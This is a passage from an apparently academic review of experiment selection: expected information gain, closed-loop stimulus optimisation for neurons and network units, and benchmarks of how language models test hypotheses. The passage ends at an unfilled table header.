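One partial remedy is to add an entry for "something else". Suppose the agent gives it a probability of 0.1, scales the other four down to total 0.9, and assumes that under "something else" the unit has an even chance of firing on any picture. The red car is then worth 0.19 bits. Another reef is worth the same, since the unit might stay silent, but each time it fires, the next reef is worth less, and the tenth is worth about a thousandth of a bit. This fits the common-sense view that repeating an experiment once or twice is sensible and repeating it ten times is not. The exact values depend on the 0.1 and the even chance, which are guesses.

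Any agent that explains a circuit has to work with a small selection of the possible hypotheses, because the number of hypotheses grows too quickly with the number of variables to write them all out. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2018), in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, note that three variables can be causally connected in 25 ways and five variables in 29,281.

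Expected information gain also depends on the probabilities assigned before the test. If the agent had started with 0.97 for "underwater scenes" and 0.01 for each of the others, the expected gain from the blue lake would be only 0.14 bits, and the agent could argue that little was left to learn. Judging agents by their own probabilities therefore excuses the overconfident ones. Auditors can substitute their own probabilities, but Coenen and colleagues observe that researchers who apply this framework to people have often adopted assumptions that make the behaviour look reasonable. An auditor could do the same for an agent, or could make a sensible agent look foolish, so the auditor should fix the probabilities before reading which tests the agent ran.

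Hypotheses in ordinary language often make no definite prediction. For example, it is unclear whether "underwater scenes" covers an aquarium photographed through the glass. If the aquarium has no fish and isn't blue, "any water" predicts a response and "blue images" and "fish" do not. The picture's expected information gain is then 0.88 bits if "underwater scenes" definitely predicts either a response or no response, but 0.60 bits if it makes the two equally likely. Khan and colleagues require the agent to write down its predictions first, which at least stops it from deciding afterwards what the label meant.

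Choosing the most informative experiment at each step can also lead to more tests on average. Suppose the agent could generate an image of a fish leaping out of a blue lake, seen from the shore. Every hypothesis except "underwater scenes" predicts a response, so the image has an expected information gain of 0.97 bits, slightly less than the lake without the fish. If the agent starts with the plain lake, it always needs exactly two tests to find the answer. If it starts with the leaping fish, it needs only one test when the unit doesn't respond, which has a probability of 0.4, and at most three otherwise, for an average of 1.9. The plain lake is still the better start for an agent that can run only two tests, because it guarantees an answer by the second.

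The loss here is small, but *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search* (Nelson, Meder and Jones, 2018) reports tasks in which neither the standard one-step measures nor the known rules of thumb were optimal. Rainforth and colleagues describe systems that avoid the problem by first training a neural network on simulated experiments to plan for the information from the whole series.

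Finally, some experiments take more time or money than others. If an image generator needs three attempts to produce a usable lake and only one to produce a blue wall, the lake yields 0.33 bits per attempt and the wall 0.72. Loredo's version of the framework allows the investigator to subtract the time or money spent from the expected information, but leaves open how to convert either into bits. Calculating the expected information gain takes a few lines of arithmetic when there are four hypotheses and a yes-or-no response. With continuous activations and many adjustable parameters, even estimating the gain of a single experiment is difficult, as Rainforth and colleagues explain.

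### When the standard is fair

Requiring an agent to always choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain would be unreasonable. The difference between 0.88 and 1.00 bits in the reef example depends on probabilities that nobody can justify to two decimal places, and a picture that is more reliable or easier to obtain could well make up for it.

An expected information gain of zero is much more robust, because a test on which all the hypotheses agree can't distinguish them, whatever their probabilities and however much noise there is. An auditor can identify such a test from just the list of hypotheses and their predictions. If an agent wrote down several rival hypotheses and kept running tests on which they agreed, when a test that separated them would have taken similar effort, it is fair to say it chose its experiments poorly. A few of those tests may have had another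 purpose, such as checking that the image generator works or that a first result wasn't a fluke, and the agent deserves credit for them if it gave that reason beforehand.

An auditor can judge experiments by expected information gain from the record of an agent that proposes several hypotheses in each round, as Haklay and colleagues' agent does, provided that the hypotheses make different predictions. If an agent works on one hypothesis at a time, as Khan and colleagues' does, every experiment would score zero, because a single hypothesis has zero entropy. The auditor then has to supply the rivals, so the judgement partly depends on whether the agent should have considered them. Criticising the agent for missing a rival is legitimate if the rival is as obvious as "any water" is when the hypothesis is "reef", but that criticism is more about the hypotheses the agent generated than the tests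 it chose.

The standard also assumes that the agent is trying to learn which hypothesis is true. Only a few interpretability agents compute expected information gain. Many of the others look for inputs that activate a unit as strongly as possible, as neuroscientists do when they choose stimuli based on a neuron's earlier responses. For that purpose, another reef that activates the unit slightly more is a success, even if every hypothesis predicted it.

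## Closed-loop stimulus optimization in neuroscience and in model interpretation

A neuroscientist who wants to know what a neuron responds to often has only a few hours to record from it, while the number of possible pictures is practically unlimited. Closed-loop stimulus optimization makes better use of those hours by choosing each new picture based on the neuron's responses to earlier ones. *From response to stimulus* (Benda, Gollisch and colleagues, 2007) describes the loop in four steps. The equipment presents a stimulus, the neuron responds, a computer records and analyses the response, and software uses the analysis to generate the next stimulus. Physiologists did this by hand before they automated it, for example by adjusting a striped pattern until they found the part of the visual field that a neuron covers.

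The software can search directly by keeping the stimuli that worked best and varying them. It can also fit a model of the neuron to the responses, use the model to find a promising stimulus, and then show that stimulus to the animal. Neuroscientists call such a model a digital twin if it can predict the neuron's response to any image, because they can run millions of simulated tests on it.

Whether a stimulus is promising depends on the experimenter's aim, which may be to get the strongest response, to learn the most about the parameters of a model, or to find the largest disagreement between rival models. These aims can require quite different stimuli, even for the same neuron. An interpretability agent may look for the strongest response, but its label is supposed to distinguish inputs that activate the unit from inputs that do not.

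### Searching for the strongest response

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched for images that would excite neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. A generative network produced each image from a code of 4,096 numbers. The first 40 images were random grey textures. A monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded the neuron's spikes. The software then kept the ten codes with the strongest responses and made 30 new ones by recombining and mutating codes from that generation, favouring those with stronger responses. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

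The neurons' firing rates changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, and the average change for each monkey was an increase of 25 to 84 spikes per second. Responses to a fixed set of reference images stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable. The best evolved image produced a significantly stronger response than the best natural image in 24 experiments, and the natural image produced the stronger response in one.

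One neuron's final evolved images showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the neuron responded most strongly to monkeys' torsos and faces. When the researchers repeated the search on other days, the evolved images looked similar but not identical. Ponce and colleagues doubt that a neuron must have a single best image.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) used a model to design stimuli in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. On the first day they showed a mouse 5,000 natural images and recorded from more than 2,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Overnight they trained a network to predict the responses and used it to generate the image predicted to excite each of 150 neurons most. Over the following days they showed these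 images to the same neurons. They did this with five mice, for 750 neurons in total.

According to the textbook account, the best stimulus for such a neuron is a Gabor patch, a small set of parallel stripes that fades at the edges. Walker and colleagues' images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their generated image than to the best Gabor patch. The difference was statistically significant for 93 of them, while only two neurons responded significantly more to the patch. Maximizing a response can therefore refute a hypothesis that specifies the best stimulus.

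Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) took a similar approach in monkey area V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that their synthetic images produced about 40 percent more activity on average than natural images did. In a harder task, they tried to excite one neuron strongly while keeping its neighbours quiet. For most of the neurons they tested, they did this with little increase in the neighbours' activity. The second task reveals more about what distinguishes a neuron, because an image that excites every neuron in the area would pass the first.

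### Activation maximization and its failures

The equivalent method for artificial networks is activation maximization. *Characterization of deep neural network features by decodability from human brain activity* describes the usual procedure, which starts from a random image and repeatedly uses backpropagation to work out how to change the image so that the unit's activation rises. (Backpropagation calculates how much a small change to each pixel would affect the activation.) In most versions the search looks for the image x that maximises

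a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Evolutionary search can do the same job without backpropagation. When Ponce and colleagues tried their method on CaffeNet, an image-recognition network, most of the evolved images activated their units more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs did. For a unit representing the category "honeycomb", the evolved image produced about 1.4 times the activation of the best photograph. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) also evaluated the method on units in artificial networks, because they could run far more experiments on them than on living neurons. An interpretability agent that writes prompts, generates pictures and keeps refining the ones with the highest activations runs a slow search of the same kind.

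Without a penalty, the method often produces patterns that look like noise to a person. But a penalty also shapes the picture, so a person looking at it cannot easily separate what the unit responds to from what the penalty allows.

A single search for the stimulus that most excites a unit finds only one peak in its response, even if there are others. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a visual neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. If an artificial unit responds to both water and cars, a search that begins near water will probably end with water. Repeating the search from different random images is a partial check for other peaks. Walker and colleagues got much the same images from different starting points, which suggests that the neurons they selected did not have many separate peaks.

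When the search runs on a model of a neuron, it may also exploit the model's mistakes. Bashivan and colleagues' models predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90 percent accuracy, but responses to the synthetic images with only about 54 percent. *NeuroVolve (2025)*, which evolves images to activate chosen regions of the human brain, guards against this by optimizing with one predictive model and choosing the final image with another.

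An interpretability agent can avoid this problem because it can measure the target model's true activation on any input. But the strongest activation may come from an input that the model will never receive in use, and then the result provides little evidence about what the unit normally does.

### Searching for information

The second aim is to learn the parameters of a model of the neuron. Lewi, in *Sequential Optimal Design of Neurophysiology Experiments*, compares this to the game of twenty questions, in which a good player chooses each question based on earlier answers. Lewi lists several possible goals for choosing stimuli, including maximizing the firing rate or information.

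Benda and colleagues describe a method by Lewi and colleagues for mapping a neuron's receptive field, the pattern of light and dark to which it responds. After each response, the software updates its probabilities for the possible receptive fields and chooses the next stimulus with the highest expected information gain. In a simulation, uncertainty fell much faster with this method than with random noise images, a standard stimulus for this purpose. Benda and colleagues state that the advantage of such methods grows with the number of parameters.

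A simple case shows why the best stimulus for this purpose may not be the one that excites the neuron most. Suppose a neuron's response to a stimulus s follows a bell-shaped curve,

r(s) = A exp(−(s − μ)² / 2w²),

and the experimenter wants to find μ, the position of the peak. Let the height A be 10 and the width w be 1. If the true peak is 0.1 further to the right than the experimenter thinks, the response at the supposed peak changes by only 0.05, because the curve is flat there. One unit to the right, on the slope, it changes by 0.60. If the noise is the same everywhere, a measurement on the slope is much better for locating the peak than a measurement at the peak itself. An experimenter who wanted to know A would do better at the peak, so the right stimulus depends on the question.

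Benda and colleagues report a related result for an auditory neuron. The experimenters searched for the set of sounds about which the neuron's firing conveyed the most information, rather than for the strongest response. The search converged on sounds at the steepest part of the neuron's response curve, and these sounds produced almost the full range of firing rates.

### Searching for disagreement

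Box and Hill's procedure served the third aim, finding out which of several models is right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) introduced the name "controversial stimuli" for inputs that researchers synthesise to make rival models disagree. The search for these inputs can work like activation maximization, except that it increases the difference between two models' predictions instead of one unit's activation.

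Benda and colleagues give an example with two tones played together to an auditory neuron. In one model, the neuron adds up the tones' amplitudes, s₁ + s₂, and in the other it adds up their energies, s₁² + s₂². If the amplitudes are scaled so that either tone alone makes the neuron fire at 150 spikes per second when its amplitude is 1, both models can predict exactly the same responses to either tone alone, at any volume, so testing single tones cannot distinguish them.

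The models make different predictions for mixtures. If both tones have an amplitude of 0.6, the amplitudes add up to 1.2, so the first model predicts more than 150 spikes per second. The energies add up to 0.72, so the second model predicts fewer. A search for the strongest response would not distinguish the models, because under both of them the neuron fires most when both tones are as loud as the experimenter allows.

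The experimenters used the iso-response method, which looks for different stimuli that all produce the same response. Gollisch and Herz (2012), in *The iso-response method*, present it as a way to measure how neurons combine their inputs. The experimenters found pairs of amplitudes that made the neuron fire at 150 spikes per second. The first model predicts that these pairs lie on a straight line, and the second predicts an ellipse. The ellipse fitted very well and the line did not.

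Controversial stimuli, like expected information gain, can't expose an error that all the candidate models share. The search may also end with a strange input that neither model predicts well, so the result favours one of them by luck.

### The peak and the boundary

A search for the strongest response finds the peak of a unit's activation, but labeling the unit also requires knowing where the activation stops. Suppose a unit responds only to the amount of blue in a picture, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. It fires only for values from 2 to 8. Its activation is 5 across most of that range and rises to 5.5 at 7.

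An optimizer will return "7", and a reader will probably conclude that the unit responds to values near 7. If they take "near 7" to mean 6 to 8, they miss two thirds of the range to which the unit responds. Further tests between 6 and 8 will all be consistent with the label, as will any further searches for a slightly better peak.

Suppose the investigator knows that the unit fires at 7 and is silent at 0 and 10. They can find each edge by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining gap. The table shows ten such tests, with values rounded to two decimal places.

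| Test | Value | Response | Where the edge must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | fires | lower edge between 0 and 3.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | silent | lower edge between 1.75 and 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.63 | fires | lower edge between 1.75 and 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.19 | fires | lower edge between 1.75 and 2.19 |
| 5 | 1.97 | silent | lower edge between 1.97 and 2.19 |
| 6 | 8.50 | silent | upper edge between 7 and 8.50 |
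| 7 | 7.75 | fires | upper edge between 7.75 and 8.50 |
| 8 | 8.13 | silent | upper edge between 7.75 and 8.13 |
| 9 | 7.94 | fires | upper edge between 7.94 and 8.13 |
| 10 | 8.03 | silent | upper edge between 7.94 and 8.03 |

Ten tests locate the lower edge to within 0.22 and the upper edge to within 0.09. If the edge is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, each test provides the full 1 bit of information. The unit did not activate in five of the tests, all of which an optimizer would have counted as failures.

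Maximizing a response works like positive testing. The optimizer behaves as if its hypothesis were that the unit responds to inputs similar to the best one so far, and it favours new inputs that should do at least as well. The comparison is imperfect because many of those inputs produce weak responses. A full run of Ponce and colleagues' method generates about 7,500 images, and the weak responses among them are evidence about where the neuron stops firing. But the algorithm uses these responses only to rank the images, and the final evolved image doesn't show them. Someone who kept the records could use the weak responses to look for the boundary between images that activate the neuron and images that don't. An interpretability agent that settles on a label after one strongly activating image, as MAIA has done, has no such record.

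The example makes bisection look better than it would in practice. If the unit also fired for values between 0.5 and 1, the ten tests would miss it, because none went below 1.75. Real pictures vary in thousands of ways, and there may be an edge along each of them. Activations also usually fall gradually, so the investigator has to choose a level that counts as the edge, such as half the peak, and then look for inputs that produce exactly that level, as in the iso-response method. Closed loops can already aim for something other than a maximum. For example, *MindPilot (2026)* searches for images that should produce a chosen pattern of electrical activity in the human brain.

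The stimulus that produces the peak response is still worth knowing when someone wants to activate the unit reliably or when nobody knows what it responds to. But Benda and colleagues judged that searches for optimal stimuli in the auditory system had made only a limited impact, perhaps because a stimulus that strongly activates a neuron need not reveal the neuron's role in processing information.

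### Diverse inputs, suppressing inputs and tests of invariance

Neuroscientists have developed several ways to learn more about a neuron than which image it responds to most. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used a digital twin to generate 20 images for each neuron. The images were as different from each other as possible, but each had to produce at least 85 percent of the predicted response to the best image.

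This method would work very well for the example unit that fires from 2 to 8. The threshold would be 85 percent of 5.5, or about 4.7, and every input from 2 to 8 would exceed it. The two most different inputs above the threshold would be 2 and 8, the edges of the range. For a unit whose activation falls gradually from its peak, the method would outline only the region of strong responses.

The researchers then showed the images to the mice. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced an average of 75 percent of the response to the best image, not far below the 85 percent the model had predicted. Many neurons had an arrangement that nobody had described before. One part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any piece of a particular texture. A single best image would have contained only one piece of that texture and would not have shown that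 other pieces also worked.

Ding and colleagues also checked that the neurons were not simply insensitive to small changes. They made control images that differed from the best image by the same amount, measured pixel by pixel, but in random directions, and the neurons responded much more weakly to them. An agent could use the same comparison when it claims a unit ignores some property. If the unit still activates after the agent changes a dog's colour, the agent should also make an equally large change to something it thinks matters, such as the dog's shape, and check that the activation falls.

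Measured tolerance also depends on which image is altered. When Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated images, the neurons' ranking of natural images changed less than their ranking of evolved ones. An agent that tests a unit's tolerance only on its best input may therefore underestimate that tolerance.

Another remedy is to search for the inputs that suppress a neuron most. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded from areas V1 (the primary visual cortex) and V4 in macaques. Many of the neurons fired steadily when the screen was blank. For each of these neurons, one visual feature raised firing above this baseline and a different feature lowered it. The images that suppressed a neuron resembled each other as much as the images that excited it did. A search for only the most exciting images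 would have missed the suppressing feature.

Suppressing inputs are less useful for neurons that are already almost silent. Franke and colleagues' models could not reliably identify the weakest stimulus for these neurons because so many images produced almost no response. Most sparse autoencoder features are also almost silent, so a search for the least activating picture would return random, unrelated pictures. A near miss, such as a picture just outside the range from 2 to 8, would be far more informative.

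### Language models in the loop

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, brought language models into this work. For each of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a digital twin ranked 1.2 million photographs. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro read detailed captions of the 15 photographs that activated the neuron most and described what excited it. For one V4 neuron, this was a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye. For neurons with enough baseline activity, Gemini also described what the 15 least activating photographs had in common. The software then generated new images from the descriptions, adjusted their position, size and angle, and measured the twin's response.

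For 96.1 percent of V4 neurons, an image generated from the description of what excited the neuron produced a stronger response than 95 percent of natural images did. The same adjustments to random images achieved this for only 8.8 percent of neurons. Descriptions of what suppressed a neuron worked almost as well in V4 but much less well in V1, where they succeeded for 56.6 percent of neurons, compared with 23.5 percent for random images. Lad and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that ordinary language may be too coarse to specify properties such as the exact angle and spacing of stripes.

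The test is weaker than these percentages make it look. A description passed if its best generated image reached the threshold, so one that was too broad could pass because of a single lucky image. One that was too narrow could also pass, because the method never checks whether images outside the description activate the neuron. The suppressing descriptions do not fill this gap, because they cover images that suppress the neuron, not other images that might activate it.

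Lad and colleagues wrote each description in a single pass and did not revise it after the test. They propose giving this work to agents that would choose what to examine next. A digital twin makes this practical because each simulated experiment takes almost no compute. Such an agent could also check for descriptions that are too narrow without generating new images. The twin has already predicted every neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, so the agent could run Klayman and Ha's positive target test on the photographs predicted to activate a given neuron.

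## How language models choose tests in controlled tasks

Nobody knows the correct label for most units, so it is hard to tell whether an agent tested its label well or was just lucky. Several groups have studied how language models choose tests in games with a hidden rule, where the researchers know the answer and can check every test against it. Many models prefer positive tests, but some of the strongest mostly run negative ones. Poor test choice is only one of the reasons models fail.

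### Guessing a rule about numbers

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's 2-4-6 task. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as −77, 75, −47. It guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers and learns whether they fit, then repeats this for 45 rounds. It is never told whether its guess about the rule is correct. An episode counts as a success if any guess matches the hidden rule, even if the model later abandons that guess. An interpretability agent's task is harder because it must settle on one label.

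Each starting triple fits four rules, and each rule is the hidden rule in one episode. The triple above fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". There are four sets of four rules, with five starting triples per set, for a total of 80 test episodes.

To classify the tests, a language model turns each guess into a short computer program, and software runs the program on the next triple. A triple that fits the guess is "compatible", which makes it a positive test. One that doesn't is "incompatible", a negative test. When one of the researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand, 197 were correct. If Iₑ and Cₑ are the numbers of incompatible and compatible tests in episode e, then

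I:C = Σ Iₑ / Σ Cₑ,

where both sums run over all episodes, and the count for each episode stops at the first correct guess. A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of negative and positive tests, and a ratio of 0.25 means four positive tests for every negative one.

The formula adds up the tests from all episodes before dividing, so longer episodes count for more, and the longest ones are the failures. Suppose a model solves one episode after three positive and three negative tests, and fails another after 40 positive and five negative tests. Its overall ratio of negative to positive tests is 8/43, or 0.19, which is much closer to the failed episode's 0.125 than to the solved episode's 1.

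The table shows the success rate for each model, with the ratio in brackets. Three Qwen3 models appear twice because Jhaveri and colleagues ran them with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. The last two columns show results with prompts meant to encourage better testing.

| Model | Standard prompt | "Think in opposites" | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
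| *With reasoning* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
| *Without reasoning* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
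| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

Every ratio is below 1, so all the models ran more positive than negative tests. With the standard prompt, positive tests made up 58 to 88 percent of the total. GPT-4o found the rule in nine episodes, each time with its first guess, before it had run any tests. In the other 71 episodes it ran 45 tests and never found the rule.

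Success rose with the ratio, and the correlation was statistically significant both for models that reasoned and for those that did not. But thinking mode raised the success of all three Qwen3 models while lowering their ratios. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 23 to 34 percent as its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Reasoning must have improved something else, such as the guesses the model made from its results.

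Part of the correlation may also arise because the ratio pools tests from solved and failed episodes. In four of the six reasoning models, failed episodes had a lower ratio than solved ones under the standard prompt, so failing less often would by itself raise the overall ratio. Pooling cannot explain the whole correlation, because Gemini-2.5-Pro had a higher ratio than the other reasoning models even in the episodes it failed.

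Successful models may instead have thought of the right rules more readily. To check this, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. The ratio still correlated modestly with success (0.34). In this version, "think in opposites" roughly doubled the ratios of the two larger models, to about 2, but one model's success rate stayed at 79 percent and the other's rose only from 77 to 79. Running more negative tests may not help much when a model already has the rival hypotheses.

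### Prompting and training models to test differently

The "think in opposites" prompt tells the model to pick a feature of an example, propose a triple with the opposite feature, and check whether that triple also fits the rule. The dual-goal prompt uses the DAX and MED version of the 2-4-6 task, in which the player looks for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't.

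The six reasoning models' average success rate rose from 42 percent to 55 percent with the "think in opposites" prompt and to 57 percent with the dual-goal prompt. For the five models without reasoning, the average rose 6 points with "think in opposites" and fell 6 points with the dual goal, and neither prompt changed their ratios significantly. Telling an agent to look for counterexamples may therefore do little if its model does not reason before it acts.

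These experiments change the prompt and keep the model the same, so they are better evidence that test choice matters than the comparison between models is. But the prompts also changed how much the models wrote. Qwen3-8B wrote almost 60 percent more text per turn with "think in opposites" and nearly twice as much with the dual goal, so some of its improvement may have come from longer reasoning. QwQ-32B wrote less with "think in opposites" and its ratio hardly changed, yet it solved 47 episodes instead of 40. That difference could be luck, or the model may have chosen better tests of each kind, which would not change the ratio.

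Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test this way without the special prompt. They recorded the tests and reasoning that Qwen3-32B produced with "think in opposites", then trained the same model to reproduce them with the standard prompt. Its success rate on rules it had not seen in training rose from 41 to 64 percent. The smaller Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 21 to 59 percent after training on the larger model's tests. But it reached 44 percent after training on tests that the larger model had chosen with the standard prompt, and its ratio did not change significantly. At least half of the smaller model's gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model, whether or not that model looked for counterexamples.

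The training also helped with some mathematics problems. After training on its own "think in opposites" tests, Qwen3-8B solved 60 percent of the problems in a competition set when it could retry up to five times, compared with 33 percent before. The larger model's gains were not statistically significant. Retrying a problem is only loosely similar to testing a hypothesis, because the researchers told the model each time its answer was wrong, while an interpretability agent has to find that out for itself.

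### Categories that start out too narrow

FALSIFYBENCH, a benchmark by Bertolazzi and colleagues, uses games about categories of things instead of numbers. In one game, the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" (a seabird) and "tarsius glis" (a small primate), and has to discover the rule, "animals". All three are vertebrates, so a natural first guess, such as "vertebrates", is too narrow. On each of up to 20 turns, the model either tests three new items and states its current hypothesis, or submits an answer. The same language model, in a separate conversation, judges whether the items fit the rule.

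If a model's hypothesis is "vertebrates", then a trout, a frog and an eagle are a positive test. They fit the rule, so the model learns nothing about its mistake. A beetle, a crab and an octopus are a negative test, and because they also fit the rule, the hypothesis must be wrong. Three chairs are a negative test too, but they don't fit the rule, as the hypothesis predicts.

Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5-Nano won 12 percent of its games and GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 percent. Positive tests made up between 24 and 82 percent of each model's tests, and models that ran more of them won less often, with a correlation of −0.78. Only 27 percent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, so not all language models prefer positive tests. These figures cannot be compared directly with those for number rules, because here a language model classified each test by what the player appeared to expect.

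The link between negative tests and winning also appears within single models, where it can't be due to stronger models doing more of both for unrelated reasons. Positive tests made up 20 percent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50 percent in the games it lost.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also measured the conclusive falsification rate, the share of tests whose result contradicts the current hypothesis. The beetle, crab and octopus would count, but the chairs would not. The rate ranged from 18 percent for Llama-4-Maverick to 59 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. Winning also requires finding a better hypothesis after refuting one, and GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games with a falsification rate of just under 50 percent.

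Many failures came from poor hypotheses. In the games they lost, most models spent more turns on hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the rule. For the rule "animals", one such hypothesis is "carnivores", which leaves out many animals and includes some plants. GPT-5.2-Chat's share of such turns was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won ones. Models also made guesses about spelling, such as that all the items start with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess about the words themselves in 92 percent of its lost games. That figure probably overstates how much these guesses contributed to losing, because lost games usually last longer and give a model more chances to make one. Stronger models sometimes hypothesized the right rule but dropped it or ran out of turns before submitting it.

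### The games reward negative tests

The main objection to these results is that the researchers designed the games so that positive testing would fail. In FALSIFYBENCH, almost every model spent more than half of its tests on hypotheses that were too narrow, and no positive test can refute such a hypothesis. The correlation of −0.94 between a model's share of positive tests and its conclusive falsification rate therefore mostly reflects the design. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose this design because scientific theories have often turned out to be special cases of broader ones, and they don't assume that negative tests are always better.

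The number games are less one-sided, because a positive test can refute a wrong guess. Suppose the starting triple is −27, 8, 27 and the model guesses "all cubes". If the hidden rule is that the first step up is larger than the second, the positive test 1, 8, 27 refutes the guess, because its steps are 7 and 19. But Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are generally broad. Half of the 16 rules in the test set each cover more than 30 percent of all possible triples, and "at least one odd number" covers 87.5 percent. Klayman and Ha's defence of positive testing concerns rare properties, so these games are a weak test of it.

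The objection does not excuse every positive test, though. Suppose a player thinks that a wrong guess is equally likely to be too narrow or too broad, and that each positive test of a guess that is too broad has an even chance of failing. After five successful positive tests, the odds are 32 to 1 that the guess, if wrong, is too narrow. The player should then try negative tests, even if it knows nothing about how the researchers built the game. It is therefore fair to criticise a model for continuing with positive tests after a long run of agreement, but not for starting with them, and a ratio for the whole game doesn't distinguish early positive tests from late ones.

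### Comparing models with an ideal player

Comparing a model's tests with the most informative ones available avoids the objection, because it favours neither kind of test in advance. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using a game that psychologists have long used with children. Some objects are "blickets", which can switch on a machine. Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them. The player places or removes one object at a time for up to 32 steps, and then has to identify the blickets. With eight objects, there are 512 possible combinations of blickets and rule.

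The ideal player always chose the available move with the highest expected information gain, and it found the answer every time under both rules. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with AND than with OR. GPT-4o explored the most efficiently of the models, while Gemma3 and deepseek-reasoner sometimes eliminated hypotheses more slowly than a player that moved objects at random. The amount of information a model had gathered predicted its success better than the number of different combinations it had tried did.

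A player who strongly expects the rule to be OR can choose poor tests, even if the choices are sensible given that belief. Suppose there are four objects and the player knows that two are blickets. There are six possible pairs under each rule, so there are 12 hypotheses. If all 12 are equally likely, testing one object alone has an expected information gain of 0.81 bits, because the machine would switch on under three of the OR hypotheses and none of the AND hypotheses. Testing two objects together has an expected gain of 1 bit, because the machine would switch on under five OR hypotheses and one AND hypothesis. But a player who is sure that the rule is OR will expect 1 bit from a single object and only 0.65 bits from a pair, and so will test objects one at a time. If the rule is AND, the machine will stay off each time. After three such tests, the player will know that the rule isn't OR,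 but all six pairs will still be possible under AND.

When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the ideal player's observations in the eight-object game, every model improved under the AND rule, but only deepseek-reasoner came close to perfect accuracy. It could interpret good evidence even though it had explored badly. GPT-4o had explored better, but it was still less accurate under AND than under OR, although the observations left only one possible answer.

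At least one newer model, GPT-5, has largely overcome the AND problem in the smaller game. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a four-object version to adults and to six language models, and required them to identify both the objects and the rule. GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 AND games and all 24 OR games, while deepseek-chat solved 1 and 11. The other four models solved between 6 and 15 of the AND games. Among adults who chose their own tests, 34 of 51 solved the AND game and 48 of 51 solved the OR game. (GPT-5's 24 games under each rule covered only six different arrangements, which it played four times each.)

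Samiei and colleagues scored each test by log₂ of the ratio of possible hypotheses before the test to those after it. The four-object game starts with 32 hypotheses, so five tests would be enough only if every test could halve the number remaining. In the AND games it solved, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for adults who solved the game and 8.5 for a group of six top performers. GPT-5 is accurate at this game and about as efficient as a successful adult.

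Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether their training carried over to a new task, a version of the blicket game. Qwen3-32B solved 57 percent of the games before training and 77 percent after training only on number rules. Qwen3-8B did not improve significantly after the same kind of training.

### Starting from someone else's hypothesis

An agent's starting hypothesis may also come from a person. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how this affects models that search a small collection of documents about fictional people and events. One question asks who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In some trials, the user says they believe the answer is Maren Corvane, which is wrong, and asks the agent to check. Three documents support each candidate, but only the correct candidate has first-hand records from the time. The agent can search or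 open a document up to eight times in total before it has to answer.

Their measure of confirmation bias is accuracy without a suggestion minus accuracy with a wrong one. It does not count positive and negative tests, so an agent that looked only for supporting evidence could still score zero if it ended up with the right answer. The table shows, in percentage points, this loss of accuracy and the drops in how often the agent's searches returned a document supporting the correct candidate and how often the agent opened one.

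| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding opposing evidence | Drop in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
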